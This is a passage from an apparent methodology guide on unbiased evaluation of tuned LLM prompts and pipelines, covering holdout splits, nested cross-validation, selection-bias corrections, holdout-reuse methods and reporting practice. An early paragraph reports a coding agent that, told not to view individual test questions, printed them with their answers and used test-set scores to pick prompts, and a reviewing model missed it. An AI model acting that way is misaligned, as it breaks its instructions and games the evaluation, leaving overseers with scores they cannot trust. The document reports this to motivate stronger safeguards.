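Before tuning begins, the developer should record which items belong to the holdout. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, saved a list of the hospital admissions in each split and computed a SHA-256 hash of each list, a short code that changes if anyone alters the list. A hash can show that the list hasn't changed, but not whether anyone has looked at the items, so access to them needs to be restricted separately.

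Written instructions are weak protection for a test set when an agent does the tuning. Ursekar and colleagues told a coding agent not to look at individual test questions but left the files accessible. The agent printed test questions with their answers several times, first while checking the dataset's format. It also scored one prompt at 62% on the test set, then decided to score another to see whether it did better. The model that reviewed the run did not count this as a violation because the rules allowed overall test scores, but the agent was using the test set to choose between prompts. Keeping the test set on a separate server that accepts only one submission would prevent both problems.

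The developer should also fix the baseline before tuning, so that nobody can later choose a weak one for comparison. Wahi's system runs the original prompt on all cases first, then divides them so that both parts have the same share of passes and failures. A developer who does this should store the individual holdout results without reading them. If the provider may have updated the model since that first run, the developer should rerun the original pipeline alongside the final one.

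The developer should set the scoring rule first and then do the final run only once. If the run crashes for a technical reason, the developer can fix the fault and restart it, but a disappointing score does not justify another run. Any edit made after seeing the score requires a new holdout.

#### A holdout that measured agreement

Murin's study followed most of these rules, but the small gap between its tuning and holdout results is weaker evidence than it looks. Three differently worded prompts extracted the same facts from hospital discharge notes, such as whether the patient lived alone. A program used 150 refinement notes to rewrite one prompt, aiming to remove its systematic disagreements with the other two. After two rounds, Murin froze all three prompts and ran them once on 150 holdout notes.

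Cohen's kappa is 1 when two prompts always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. The median kappa was 0.70 on both the refinement and the holdout notes, 0.66 on a later sample of 1,000 notes, and 0.65 on one of 5,000. The slight decline may come from a change in which facts are counted, because the median excludes facts that are too rare in a sample and so includes more facts in larger samples.

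These results show that the prompts agreed about as well on new notes as on the refinement notes. As Murin points out, this agreement does not mean the answers were right, because three prompts can all produce the same wrong answer. The median could also miss overfitting of the rewritten prompt, because a third of the comparisons were between the two prompts the program had not changed, and the rewriting targeted only certain facts.

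Murin divides the notes by hospital admission and does not mention keeping all of a patient's notes in the same set. Few patients are likely to appear in both sets, because each has only 150 notes drawn from a pool of 331,793. In a dataset with many notes from a few patients, the same method could leak a good deal of information between the sets.

### Dividing the 250 questions

The developer in the running example can fill all three roles with the existing five splits. Splits 1 and 2 are for reading failures, one in each round of tuning. Split 3 is the gate, and splits 4 and 5 remain the holdout of 100 questions. If the questions come from 50 documents, each split gets ten whole documents. The developer saves and hashes the lists, stores the holdout where the tuning code cannot access it, and keeps a copy of the original pipeline.

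At the end of each round, the developer runs the best new version on split 3 and keeps it unless it scores lower than the version before that round. With 50 questions and 15% of outcomes changing, this rule rejects about 43% of versions that make no real difference and 14% of those that truly gain 5 points. The filter is weak, but it is likely to catch a version that breaks many answers. Because the developer applies it only twice, choosing versions by their split 3 scores adds little optimistic bias.

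If the developer read only split 1 and added split 2 to the holdout, the smallest detectable gain would fall from 10.4 to 8.6 points, a modest benefit for giving up a round of tuning.

After freezing the tuned pipeline, the developer runs it and the original once each on splits 4 and 5. Suppose the original gets 62 of the 100 questions right and the tuned one gets 69, because tuning fixed 11 answers and broke 4. The tuned pipeline's accuracy is 69%, with a 95% range of about 60% to 78%. The gain is 7 points, with a 95% range of about −0.5 to 14.5 and an exact p-value of 0.12. The tuned pipeline is probably better, but the test has not established this. To detect a 5-point gain reliably, the developer would need about 360 more questions.

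## Statistical corrections for selection and reuse

A holdout of 100 questions leaves a 95% confidence interval about 18 percentage points wide, and the 150 questions used for tuning don't narrow it. Several statistical methods are designed to give a fair score from questions that also helped to choose the pipeline. Most require either a program that does all the tuning or a list of candidates fixed before anyone sees a score.

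### Nested cross-validation

Cross-validation divides the items into groups called folds, trains a model on all but one fold, and tests it on the remaining one. It repeats this with each fold held out in turn, so every item is used for testing. The average score is a fair estimate of how a fixed training method performs. But if someone cross-validates many settings and reports the best score, that score has the same selection bias as the best score among many prompts.

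Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this bias on simulated gene measurements that were unrelated to the class labels. Each dataset had 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 random measurements, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%. They tuned two standard classifiers by picking the settings with the lowest cross-validated error. Over at least 1,000 datasets, this lowest error averaged 37.8% for one classifier and 41.7% for the other. On more than a fifth of the datasets, it was over 20 points below the true rate.

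Nested cross-validation removes the bias by treating the tuning as part of the training:

1. Divide the items into outer folds.
2. Set one fold aside and run the whole tuning procedure on the rest, including any inner splits it uses to choose a winner.
3. Freeze the winner and score it on the fold set aside.
4. Start the tuning again from scratch for each of the other folds, then average the scores.

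In the same simulation, the nested estimate for the first classifier averaged 54.2%, slightly above the true error of 50%. For the second classifier, Varma and Simon used data in which ten genes differed between the classes, and the nested estimate was 35.3% against a true error of 32.0%. They attribute both gaps to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That cannot explain the first gap, because extra samples don't help when there is nothing to learn. More likely, leaving out one sample left 19 of its class and 20 of the other, which biased the classifier towards the wrong class.

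Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, found smaller biases on more ordinary data. On 13 benchmarks, they compared tuning a classifier's two settings once on all the data before cross-validation with tuning them separately inside each fold. Tuning once made the error rate look lower on every benchmark, by an average of 0.28 percentage points (range 0.02 to 1.19). The bias averaged 0.57 points on the four benchmarks with 200 or fewer training examples and 0.15 on the other nine.

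They note that researchers sometimes tune by hand on all the data in a "preliminary study" before splitting it at random for testing. A developer who tunes a prompt on all 250 questions and then averages its scores over new random splits makes the same mistake.

The biases on these benchmarks are probably a poor guide to those from tuning prompts and controllers, which have far more than two settings to adjust. When Cawley and Talbot gave their classifier a separate setting for each of the 13 inputs in a heart dataset, its score on the tuning criterion improved, but its test error rose from 16.7% to 22.8%. Nested cross-validation would have measured the higher error correctly, but it would not have prevented it.

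A common shortcut, tempting when a prompt optimizer is expensive to run, is to tune in only a few folds and reuse the settings in the rest. Cawley and Talbot tested this by tuning on the first five of 100 random divisions and using the median settings for all 100. On the heart data, the shortcut made one classifier's error look 1.01 points too low and another's only 0.27, so it can distort comparisons between classifiers as well as individual error estimates.

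#### What it measures for a prompt optimizer

With 250 questions and five outer folds, a developer would use an optimizer to tune a prompt on 200 questions and then test it on the other 50, five times over. A sixth search on all 250 questions would then produce the prompt that the developer uses. If each search takes about 250 model runs, as with Liu and colleagues' optimizer, the whole procedure takes about 1,500 runs for tuning and 250 for testing.

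In return, all 250 questions count towards the final score. Its standard error is roughly 3 points, compared with 4.6 for a holdout of 100. The true standard error may be higher because any two of the searches share most of their tuning questions. Cawley and Talbot cite a proof that no unbiased estimate of the score's variance exists.

The score is an average over searches that each return a different prompt, so it measures how well the optimizer does on this kind of task with 200 questions, not how well the final prompt does. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* makes the same point about medical classifiers, where the cross-validated error describes the method of building a model and not any specific model. A single prompt can be noticeably better or worse than average. In the three runs by Lumer and colleagues, which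 differed only in the random seed, the gain on test tasks ranged from 0.079 to 0.130. A developer who needs the accuracy of one particular prompt needs questions that were not used to produce it.

A person tuning by hand would remember questions from earlier rounds, so only the first of the five scores would be uncontaminated. Five developers working independently could each take one fold, but the average score would then describe a typical developer rather than any one of them.

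A program can carry over information too, for example if an agent that rewrites prompts keeps its notes from earlier folds. The developer can also spoil the result by changing the optimizer after seeing the nested score and rerunning everything. Choosing between optimizers by their nested scores brings back selection bias at a higher level. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* considers including this choice in the nested procedure, but warns that this would take an extreme amount of computation and be hard to interpret.

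### Corrections from stored scores

If the developer wrote all the candidates before scoring any of them, they can correct for the bias without further model runs, using only a record of which items each candidate got right.

Cross-fitting uses each half of the items to check the choice made on the other half:

1. Divide the items at random into halves A and B.
2. Find the candidate with the highest score on A and record its score on B.
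3. Find the candidate with the highest score on B and record its score on A.
4. Average the two recorded scores.

The result estimates the accuracy of a candidate chosen using half the items. This is usually a little lower than the accuracy of one chosen using all of them, because selection is less reliable with fewer items. The two halves may also select different candidates, in which case the average does not estimate the accuracy of either one.

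A bootstrap correction instead estimates the winner's optimism and subtracts it:

1. Draw a new set of the same size from the items, with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all.
2. Find the candidate with the highest score on the new set and subtract its score on the original items.
3. Repeat this a thousand times or more and average the differences.
4. Subtract that average from the original winner's score.

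This bootstrap correction is too small on average. It treats the original scores as true accuracies, but noise makes those scores differ more than the true accuracies do, and larger differences reduce the optimism. For equally good candidates, the formula from Hu and Tang implies that the bootstrap estimate is only 1/√2, or about 71%, of the actual optimism. The share is larger when the candidates' true accuracies differ.

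The simplest correction subtracts √(2 ln N) standard errors from the best score among N candidates. This is a rough upper limit on how much chance inflates that score on average. The correction requires only the number of candidates and the number of items.

The table compares these methods for ten prompts that each have a true accuracy of 70%, assuming a correlation of 0.8 and 50 questions. The figures are approximate and in percentage points. The typical error is again the root mean squared error.

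| Method | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | +4.5 | 7.5 |
| Choose on 25 questions, score on the other 25 | 0 | 9.2 |
| Cross-fitting | 0 | 6.6 |
| Bootstrap | +1.3 | 6.3 |
| Formula with N = 10 | −9.4 | 11.2 |
| Formula with an effective number of 1.5 | −1.3 | 6.2 |

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* compared six methods of these types on its stored scores, measuring their bias, their mean squared error and how often their 90% intervals contained the true accuracy. The formula with an effective number of candidates did better than the formula with the full number on all three measures, and no other method had a lower mean squared error. The formula with the full number overcorrected so much that reporting the raw score was better. The same happens in the calculated table, where that formula's correction is three times the real optimism. A correction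 makes the estimate worse on average once it exceeds twice the real optimism.

The effective number works partly by coincidence. The 1.5 in the table is a participation ratio, which is too low to describe the best of several scores, but √(2 ln N) is too high for small pools, and the two errors nearly cancel. With about 2.4, the number that correctly describes the ten prompts, the formula would subtract almost 9 points instead of 4.5. The formula also falls short of the preprint's largest measured bias, 8.8 points on 100 items, giving at most 7.9 points with 3.5 effective candidates. It is safer to estimate the correlation from the items on which candidates disagree and subtract e(N) × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − r), though this subtracts too much if some candidates are really better than others.

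None of these corrections can remove the bias from adaptive reuse. In the earlier calculation, ten useless edits raised a pipeline's score on split 1 from 70% to 85%. The last version would score about 85% on either half of that split, so cross-fitting would select it on one half, test it on the other and still report about 85%.

### SIREN

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, avoid this problem by starting after the tuning is over. Their method, SIREN, needs a separate pool of items that the tuning never used:

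1. Freeze a shortlist of candidates from the search.
2. Divide the separate pool at random into two halves.
3. Score every candidate on the first half and turn the scores into weights, with more weight for higher scores.
4. Score every candidate on the second half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat this with new random halves, ten times in the main experiments, and average the results.

If S and T are a candidate's scores on the first and second halves, then

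weight of candidate k = exp(Sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ/τ)

estimate = average over the divisions of Σₖ (weight of candidate k × Tₖ)

A low temperature τ puts nearly all the weight on the top candidate, and a high one spreads it evenly. SIREN also calculates a confidence interval that allows for noise in both the weights and the final scores, without running the search again.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, with eleven models, two tuning methods and four budgets. They compared it with the usual practice of picking the best candidate on the whole pool and reporting its score on that same pool. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each method's average score and a common reference value.

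| Questions and tuning method | Winner's own score | SIREN |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 |

#### How much of the gap is optimism

These gaps are measured against the value that SIREN's weighting rule gives over 100,000 random divisions of the same scores, not against the winner's accuracy, so they do not measure the optimism of the winner's score. With the temperature of 1 in these experiments, the rule gives good and bad candidates nearly equal weight. For example, two candidates with scores of 0.40 and 0.30 get weights of about 0.52 and 0.48. The reference is therefore close to the average accuracy of the shortlist.

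Suppose one candidate in a shortlist of ten has a true accuracy of 40% and the other nine have 30%. The rule gives the best candidate a weight of 11%, so the reference value is 31.1%. A developer who deploys the best candidate and correctly reports 40% would appear about 9 points too optimistic.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the difference and also compare each method with a target based on its own rule. Against those targets, the winner's score was 0.22 points too high on average over all 176 combinations, compared with 1.85 against the common reference. SIREN was 0.05 points too low. Taken at face value, this means only about an eighth of the 1.85-point gap was optimism.

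The real share is probably larger. To calculate these targets, the researchers redrew the questions, picked a winner on each redraw and looked up its score on the original pool. No candidate can score higher there than the original winner, so the error in the winner's score is never negative. More importantly, the comparison treats scores on the original pool as true accuracies, which ignores the winner's luck with those questions.

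The formula for equally good candidates gives a rough estimate of that luck. With ten candidates, about 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 30% and a correlation of 0.8, the winner's score would be about 1 point too high. Real differences between the candidates would reduce this, so the true optimism was probably between a few tenths of a point and 1 point. Much of the rest of the gap probably came from comparing the best candidate with a near-average of the shortlist.

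This also weakens the claim that reporting the winner's score often leads to the wrong deployment decision. The winner's score correctly indicated whether tuning beat the default prompt in 109 of the 176 cases when judged against the common reference, compared with 167 for SIREN. When each method was judged against its own target, both were correct in 165 cases.

A separate simulation gives cleaner evidence that SIREN removes optimism. All its candidates were equally good, so every weighting rule had the same target. With 50 candidates and 500 items, the winner's score was 4.29 points too high on average, and its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 49.3% of the time. Intervals centred on SIREN's estimate did so about 95% of the time.

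The method suits someone who wants to know how good a shortlist is as a whole, or who will pick from it at random with these weights. The prompts the tuner returned were more accurate than the weighted rule by 0.35 points in one experiment with a single model on the law questions, and by 0.80 points in another. Lowering the temperature brings the estimate closer to the best candidate, but makes the intervals less reliable when candidates are nearly tied. In one simulation, coverage fell to 89.8% when all the weight went to the top scorer.

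A developer who has already chosen a prompt and has a separate pool of examples doesn't need these corrections. Running that prompt once on the whole pool gives an unbiased score for the version users will get.

### Limiting what a holdout reveals

When a developer checks a holdout many times during tuning, each result reveals a little about the holdout items, and later edits can exploit that information. Two methods from 2015 limit what each check reveals by putting a program between the developer and the holdout. Both hide the correct answers from the developer, and one also hides the questions.

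#### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a method called Thresholdout. The developer chooses a threshold, such as 1 point, and a budget for the number of times the program may report a discrepancy. For each candidate, the program does the following:

1. It calculates the difference between the candidate's scores on the tuning items and on the holdout.
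2. It adds random noise to the threshold and compares the difference with it.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the tuning score, so the developer learns only that the two scores are close.
4. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with some noise added and deducts one from the budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that hardly depend on any single record. If no answer depends much on one holdout item, the developer cannot fit the pipeline to individual items. With a large holdout, the program can check very many candidates as long as few of them overfit the tuning items.

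With 100 items, each item moves the score by one point, so hiding its effect takes a lot of noise. Under the simplest condition for which Dwork and colleagues prove a guarantee, the best guarantee for one candidate at 95% confidence is an error of at most 22 points with 100 items and 31 points with 50. Even with a budget of one, reaching the 22-point guarantee takes noise with a standard deviation of about 13 points in the answer and 52 points in each comparison with the threshold, which makes the answers useless for tuning.

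Their full theorem, which covers all the answers together, requires about a million holdout items for ten candidates, a budget of one and errors of at most 10 points. If the program answered only "accept" or "reject", the counting argument described earlier would need about 530 items to keep all the holdout scores within 10 points of the true accuracies.

A developer could give up the guarantee and add very little noise, but choosing the threshold would still be a problem on small splits. In the running example, the difference between the scores on 150 pilot questions and 100 holdout questions has a standard error of 5.9 points. Even for a pipeline with no optimistic bias, the difference would exceed a threshold of 1 point 87% of the time and use up the budget. It would rarely exceed a threshold of 12 points, but if tuning had inflated the pilot score by 9 points, the program would still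 return that inflated score about 70% of the time.

#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed their method for machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit many entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The organiser chooses a step size, and the program handles each entry as follows:

1. It scores the entry on the holdout.
2. If the score beats the best published score by more than the step size, it publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step.
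3. Otherwise, it repeats the old best score.

A contestant therefore learns nothing from small changes in score. The published number estimates the best accuracy among all entries so far, and the program gives no separate estimate for an entry that fails to improve on it. Blum and Hardt prove that the worst-case error of the published number grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of entries. If the leaderboard publishes every score instead, the error can grow with the square root of the number of entries.

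The guarantee is meant for large test sets. For ten entries and 100 items, the tightest bound it gives at 95% confidence is about 65 points, whatever the step size. Reducing that to 10 points takes about 26,000 items. Blum and Hardt also prove that, in the worst case, no method's error can shrink faster than √(log k/n) for k candidates and n items, even when all the candidates are fixed in advance, so a better reporting method cannot replace a larger test set.

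The bounds describe the worst case, and the Ladder can still reduce the bias of an ordinary search on a small split. In the earlier example, each useless edit changes exactly four of 50 answers, and keeping every edit that raises the score adds 15 points in ten attempts. Ignoring rounding, suppose the Ladder accepts only gains of more than two questions. A useless edit then passes only if all four changes are fixes, which happens once in 16 attempts, so the bias after ten attempts falls to 5 points.

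But the stricter rule also rejects most real improvements. An edit that changes four answers and raises true accuracy by 2 points would pass only 15% of the time. A minimum gain such as the one Nakajima proposed for gates has the same trade-off. Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets the step automatically by publishing only statistically significant improvements, but few edits of this size would be significant on 50 questions.

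The protection weakens further when several people or programs tune on the same holdout. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that, when each account has its own Ladder, the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten agents searching in parallel and sharing their results would need about ten times as many items as one. A developer with only 50 or 100 holdout questions will get more from them by saving them for a single final test.

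## What to report

In the running example, "69 of 100 correct on the two untouched splits (95% interval roughly 59% to 77%)" is a better headline than "74.4% averaged over five splits". The average is arithmetically correct, but most readers will take it as the accuracy to expect on new questions. If the developer scored ten versions on each pilot split, a short table can hold the remaining results.

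| Split | Use | Versions scored | Best score in tuning | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tuning | 10 | 80% | |
| 2 | Tuning | 10 | 78% | |
| 3 | Tuning | 10 | 76% | |
| 4 and 5 | Holdout, used once | 2 (original and final) | | 69 of 100 |

### The rules and the errors they prevent

The headline number should come from the holdout alone, because including the tuning split in the average would bias it upward. Giving the count as well as the percentage shows readers how small the test was and lets them calculate a confidence interval.

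The pilot scores belong in a separate, labelled column. They are worth publishing because the gap between their mean (78%) and the test score (69%) is a rough indication of how much tuning inflated them. But if they share a column with the test score, someone will average all the scores or quote the highest.

Readers also need the number of versions scored on each split, including rejected ones and any scored by a program. On 50 questions, the expected optimism for similar, equally good versions rises from about 1.6 points with two versions to 7.3 with a hundred. Nakajima's list of how many candidates failed at each stage is a good example.

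The developer should state how often anyone consulted the holdout and what changed afterwards, including any changes to the scoring rule. A test score applies only to the exact pipeline that ran, so a later edit to the prompt leaves the new version untested. Suppose the developer finds after the test that the scoring program marked three correct answers wrong because of their spelling. Fixing this is reasonable, but the developer should re-mark all answers from both pipelines, because checking only the tuned pipeline's failures can raise its score but never lower it. The developer should then publish the old and new scores.

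### Intervals for small samples

The usual 95% confidence interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, can be much too narrow on small tests. If a pipeline gets 20 of 20 questions right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* simulated tests of 100 questions, with true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and found that this interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

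That paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for a single score. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated at that accuracy instead of at the observed score. If q is the observed score, n the number of questions and z = 1.96, its limits are

(q + z²/(2n) ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

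For 69 of 100, the Wilson interval is 59% to 77%, compared with 60% to 78% from the usual formula. For 20 of 20, it is 84% to 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) found that the Wilson interval's coverage was mostly within 2.5 points of the intended 95%, with a low of 89% for 11 items and a true accuracy of 95%. The paper prefers the slightly more conservative Agresti–Coull interval, which is also 59% to 77% for 69 of 100.

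A claimed improvement needs its own confidence interval, based on running both pipelines on the same questions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the Bonett–Price interval for paired differences between right-or-wrong scores. This method adds one each to the counts of fixed and broken answers and two to the number of questions, then applies the usual paired formula. In the running example, tuning fixed 11 of the 100 holdout answers and broke 4, so the adjusted shares are 12/102 and 5/102, and the interval for the gain is about −1 to 15 points.

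The adjustment barely matters there, but it can change the conclusion on a smaller test. With four fixes and no breaks in 20 questions, the usual interval runs from 2.5 to 37.5 points and seems to establish a gain. The Bonett–Price interval runs from −2 to 39 points, which includes zero. Four changed answers are also too few to establish a gain under an exact test, which gives a p-value of 0.125.

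*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends a Bayesian method for paired comparisons. In Arawjo's later simulations, the Bonett–Price interval had better coverage in the worst cases, so it seems the safer default, and it is easier to calculate. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. On paired right-or-wrong data, none of the bootstrap methods reached the intended coverage even at 100 items. These intervals also assume that the answers are marked correctly. If a language model marks them, Arawjo recommends a correction based on a random sample that people have also marked.

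### When there is no clean holdout

If the developer used every question for tuning, the report should say so next to the score. For example, it could say, "Accuracy was 78% on the 150 questions used for tuning. We scored about 30 versions and had no untouched test set. Accuracy on new questions is probably lower." An ordinary confidence interval around the 78% would mislead readers because it doesn't account for the optimistic bias from tuning.

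A corrected score is acceptable if the developer wrote all the candidates in advance, says which correction they used and gives the raw score. A corrected score would be misleading after step-by-step tuning. SIREN needs a separate pool of questions.

A developer without a holdout may still have an unbiased score in the tuning log, such as the first score on split 3 in the running example. They can report it as the accuracy of an earlier version on 50 questions, as long as they did not choose among several versions by comparing scores on that split.

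If a developer edits the pipeline after seeing its holdout score and then tests it on the holdout again, the report should give both scores in order and describe the edits between them. Suppose the frozen pipeline scores 69%, the developer rewrites two rules, and the new version scores 73% on the same 100 questions. The 69% is a clean result for the first version, but the 73% may be inflated. If the report gave only the 73%, readers would not know that the developer had two versions to choose from.

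The effect of a second look at the evaluation split depends on what the developer saw. If the developer saw only the total score, choosing the better of two similar, equally good versions inflates the score by about 1 point on 100 questions, and choosing the best of ten inflates it by about 3. If the developer read the failed questions and wrote rules for them, the bias could be much larger. A restart after a technical crash is also worth reporting briefly.

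### Unequal tuning

A clean holdout doesn't make a comparison fair if one method was tuned more than the other. Researchers often revise their own method many times and run the competing method once, with the first prompt that works. The holdout then measures both pipelines correctly, but the difference between their scores reflects the extra tuning as well as the methods.

In the earlier example of ten prompts with different true accuracies, the prompt that scored highest on 50 questions had a true accuracy about 3 points above the average. Suppose two equally good methods have prompts that vary this much. If a researcher picks the best of ten prompts in the same way for one method and writes a single prompt for the other, the first method will lead by about 3 points on average, however many fresh questions the test has.

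*Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (Silver, 2026) shows how hard such an advantage is to detect. Silver wrote two prompts that tell GPT-4.1 to solve planning problems, adjusting one to raise its score on ten tasks and the other to lower it. The first tells the model to narrate the plan as a story and scored 80%, while the second tells it to explain its planning step by step and scored 30%. Both look like reasonable attempts. A researcher could give the second prompt to a baseline and publish both in full, and reviewers would probably not notice that the comparison was unfair.

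The 50-point gap is probably exaggerated. It amounts to five tasks, and even if the better prompt solved every task that the worse one did, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.06. Silver also used the same ten tasks to search for a high-scoring prompt and a low-scoring one, so both would probably score closer to the middle on new tasks. But the argument depends only on readers being unable to tell from a prompt how much someone adjusted it.

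Silver's post relays Nishanth Kumar's suggestion to have a language model paraphrase the prompts and to report those results too. This could expose a score that depends on lucky wording, but it would not expose rules copied from test questions, because a good paraphrase keeps them.

Weak starting prompts inflate reported gains, much as unequal tuning has in research on algorithms for training neural networks. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 such algorithms and tuned all of them carefully. Most of the speed advantages claimed over AdamW, the usual choice, disappeared, and for the largest models tested the best alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast. In *AutoTuneBench* (2026), the best tuned version of one small program ran 10.6 times as fast as the naive starting code but only 2.03 times as fast as a competent baseline.

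#### Equal tuning budgets

The obvious remedy is to give every method the same tuning budget. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) did this for training algorithms, giving each one 100 trials on two datasets and 50 on two others. It then retrained each winning configuration with three random seeds and reported the resources used by the whole search.

Prompt searches are harder to equalise because their budgets can be measured in several ways. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gave its own method and GEPA the same number of model calls, but on one benchmark GEPA generated about 70 million characters and the paper's method about 46 million. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) notes that one optimizer's budget was only nominally equal, because half the places in its pool held prompts whose answers the scoring program couldn't read. Hand-tuning is even harder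 to equalise because researchers know their own method best.

Luck also affects the search, even when budgets are equal. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, three GEPA runs, each with a budget of 16,700 calls, scored 56.7%, 41.3% and 40.2% on HotpotQA. A competing method that scored 50% would have beaten two of these runs and lost to the third. A fair comparison therefore needs equal budgets and several searches per method.

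*EngiAgent* (2026) rejects a common budget on the grounds that agents differ too much in design and it would penalise some of them. It ran each competing agent in its recommended configuration and reported running time, tokens and cost. This is a reasonable way to compare the resources agents use at run time, but the figures don't show how many versions of each agent the researchers tried. *HarnessBridge* (2026) used the same model, tasks and limits for every harness, and left existing harnesses at their official settings without tuning them for the benchmark. That comparison is useful to someone choosing between a trained controller and a standard harness, but it doesn't show how well the standard harness would do after a similar tuning effort.

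When budgets differ, the researcher can disclose the difference and make weaker claims. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* reports that, on a benchmark of online comments, four optimizers had a larger budget for one random seed than for the others. It therefore does not rank the methods on that benchmark.

Another option is to show results for every tuning budget. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) plots the best speed a user can expect after trying from 1 to 100 settings. For prompts, such a curve should show accuracy on fresh questions, because the best score on the tuning questions rises by luck alone as more prompts are tried.

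None of this is necessary if the only claim is that tuning improved a particular pipeline. Zhang and colleagues, for example, compare tuned pipelines with an untuned default to measure the effect of tuning. Equal budgets matter when someone claims that one method is better than another.

### What existing guidance covers

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a detailed reporting checklist for AI evaluations, based on a review of 52 papers. Under "Splits & Holdouts", it calls for evaluators to explain how and why they separate pilot, tuning, evaluation and holdout data, what rules they follow for revising items after pilot feedback, and how they protect the holdout in later use. Complete answers would reveal most of the problems with a pooled average.

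No item is directly about reporting how many candidates were scored on each split. The closest items cover multiple comparisons and flexible analysis choices, which a prompt developer might not connect with tuning.

The online system that Reuel and colleagues built from the checklist records much less. For datasets hosted on the platform Hugging Face, it has a field for the split, with the values train, val and test, so a test split that a developer used once gets the same label as one used thirty times. Reuel and colleagues leave decisions about the process, such as pilot runs, to linked documents like preregistrations, which are plans published before the evaluation. But none of the 635 benchmarks in the system had a preregistration link. Some links may be missing because the existing databases that supply the records don't collect them.

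*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2026) measured how often nine methodological pitfalls occur in security research that uses language models. Two reviewers read each of 72 papers published at leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained.

Two of the nine sound relevant to prompt tuning, but neither covers it. "Data leakage" means that test data may have been used to train or fine-tune the model. The reviewers found it present, partly present or likely in 47 papers. "Prompt sensitivity" means using one fixed prompt for all models and experiments, or a prompt too vague for the task. It affected 23 papers. A researcher who tuned a detailed prompt for each model on the test questions could avoid both.

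The review therefore can't show how common optimistic bias from prompt tuning is. Leaving the bias out doesn't imply that it is rare, because Evertz and colleagues chose pitfalls that are new or more serious with language models. Some of the same researchers covered the general problem in an earlier review, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020). They call it "biased parameter selection", where a method's final settings depend indirectly on the test set, and recommend using a separate validation set. They also list inadequate baselines as a pitfall.

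Papers should also name the exact model version. The most common pitfall Evertz and colleagues found was a model description too vague to identify the version, which occurred in 53 of the 72 papers. When they repeated a hate-speech experiment whose original paper named only "GPT-4", three versions from that family scored 88.7%, 77.2% and 82.5%. An unnoticed change of version between the baseline and final runs could easily shift the score by more than any gain from tuning.

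### A minimum version

Full disclosure can be a burden for a small project. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators have rarely taken up long forms, and their own system accepts incomplete records. For a developer with one pipeline and a few hundred questions, four lines are enough:

1. Test: 69 of 100 untouched questions correct (95% interval 59% to 77%), one run.
2. Baseline: original pipeline, 62 of 100 on the same questions. Tuning fixed 11 answers and broke 4.
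3. Tuning: about 30 versions on 150 other questions. Best scores on the three splits were 80%, 78% and 76%.
4. Changes since the test: none.

A project that claims no improvement can leave out the second line. One without a holdout writes "Test: none" in the first.

The number of versions is the only figure here that the developer might not have. Silver asks how anyone can honestly report a process that amounted to "I varied the words until it worked", but doesn't answer. A rough count would still be useful, because mistaking 20 versions for 10 changes the expected optimism by only about 1 point for similar prompts on 50 questions.
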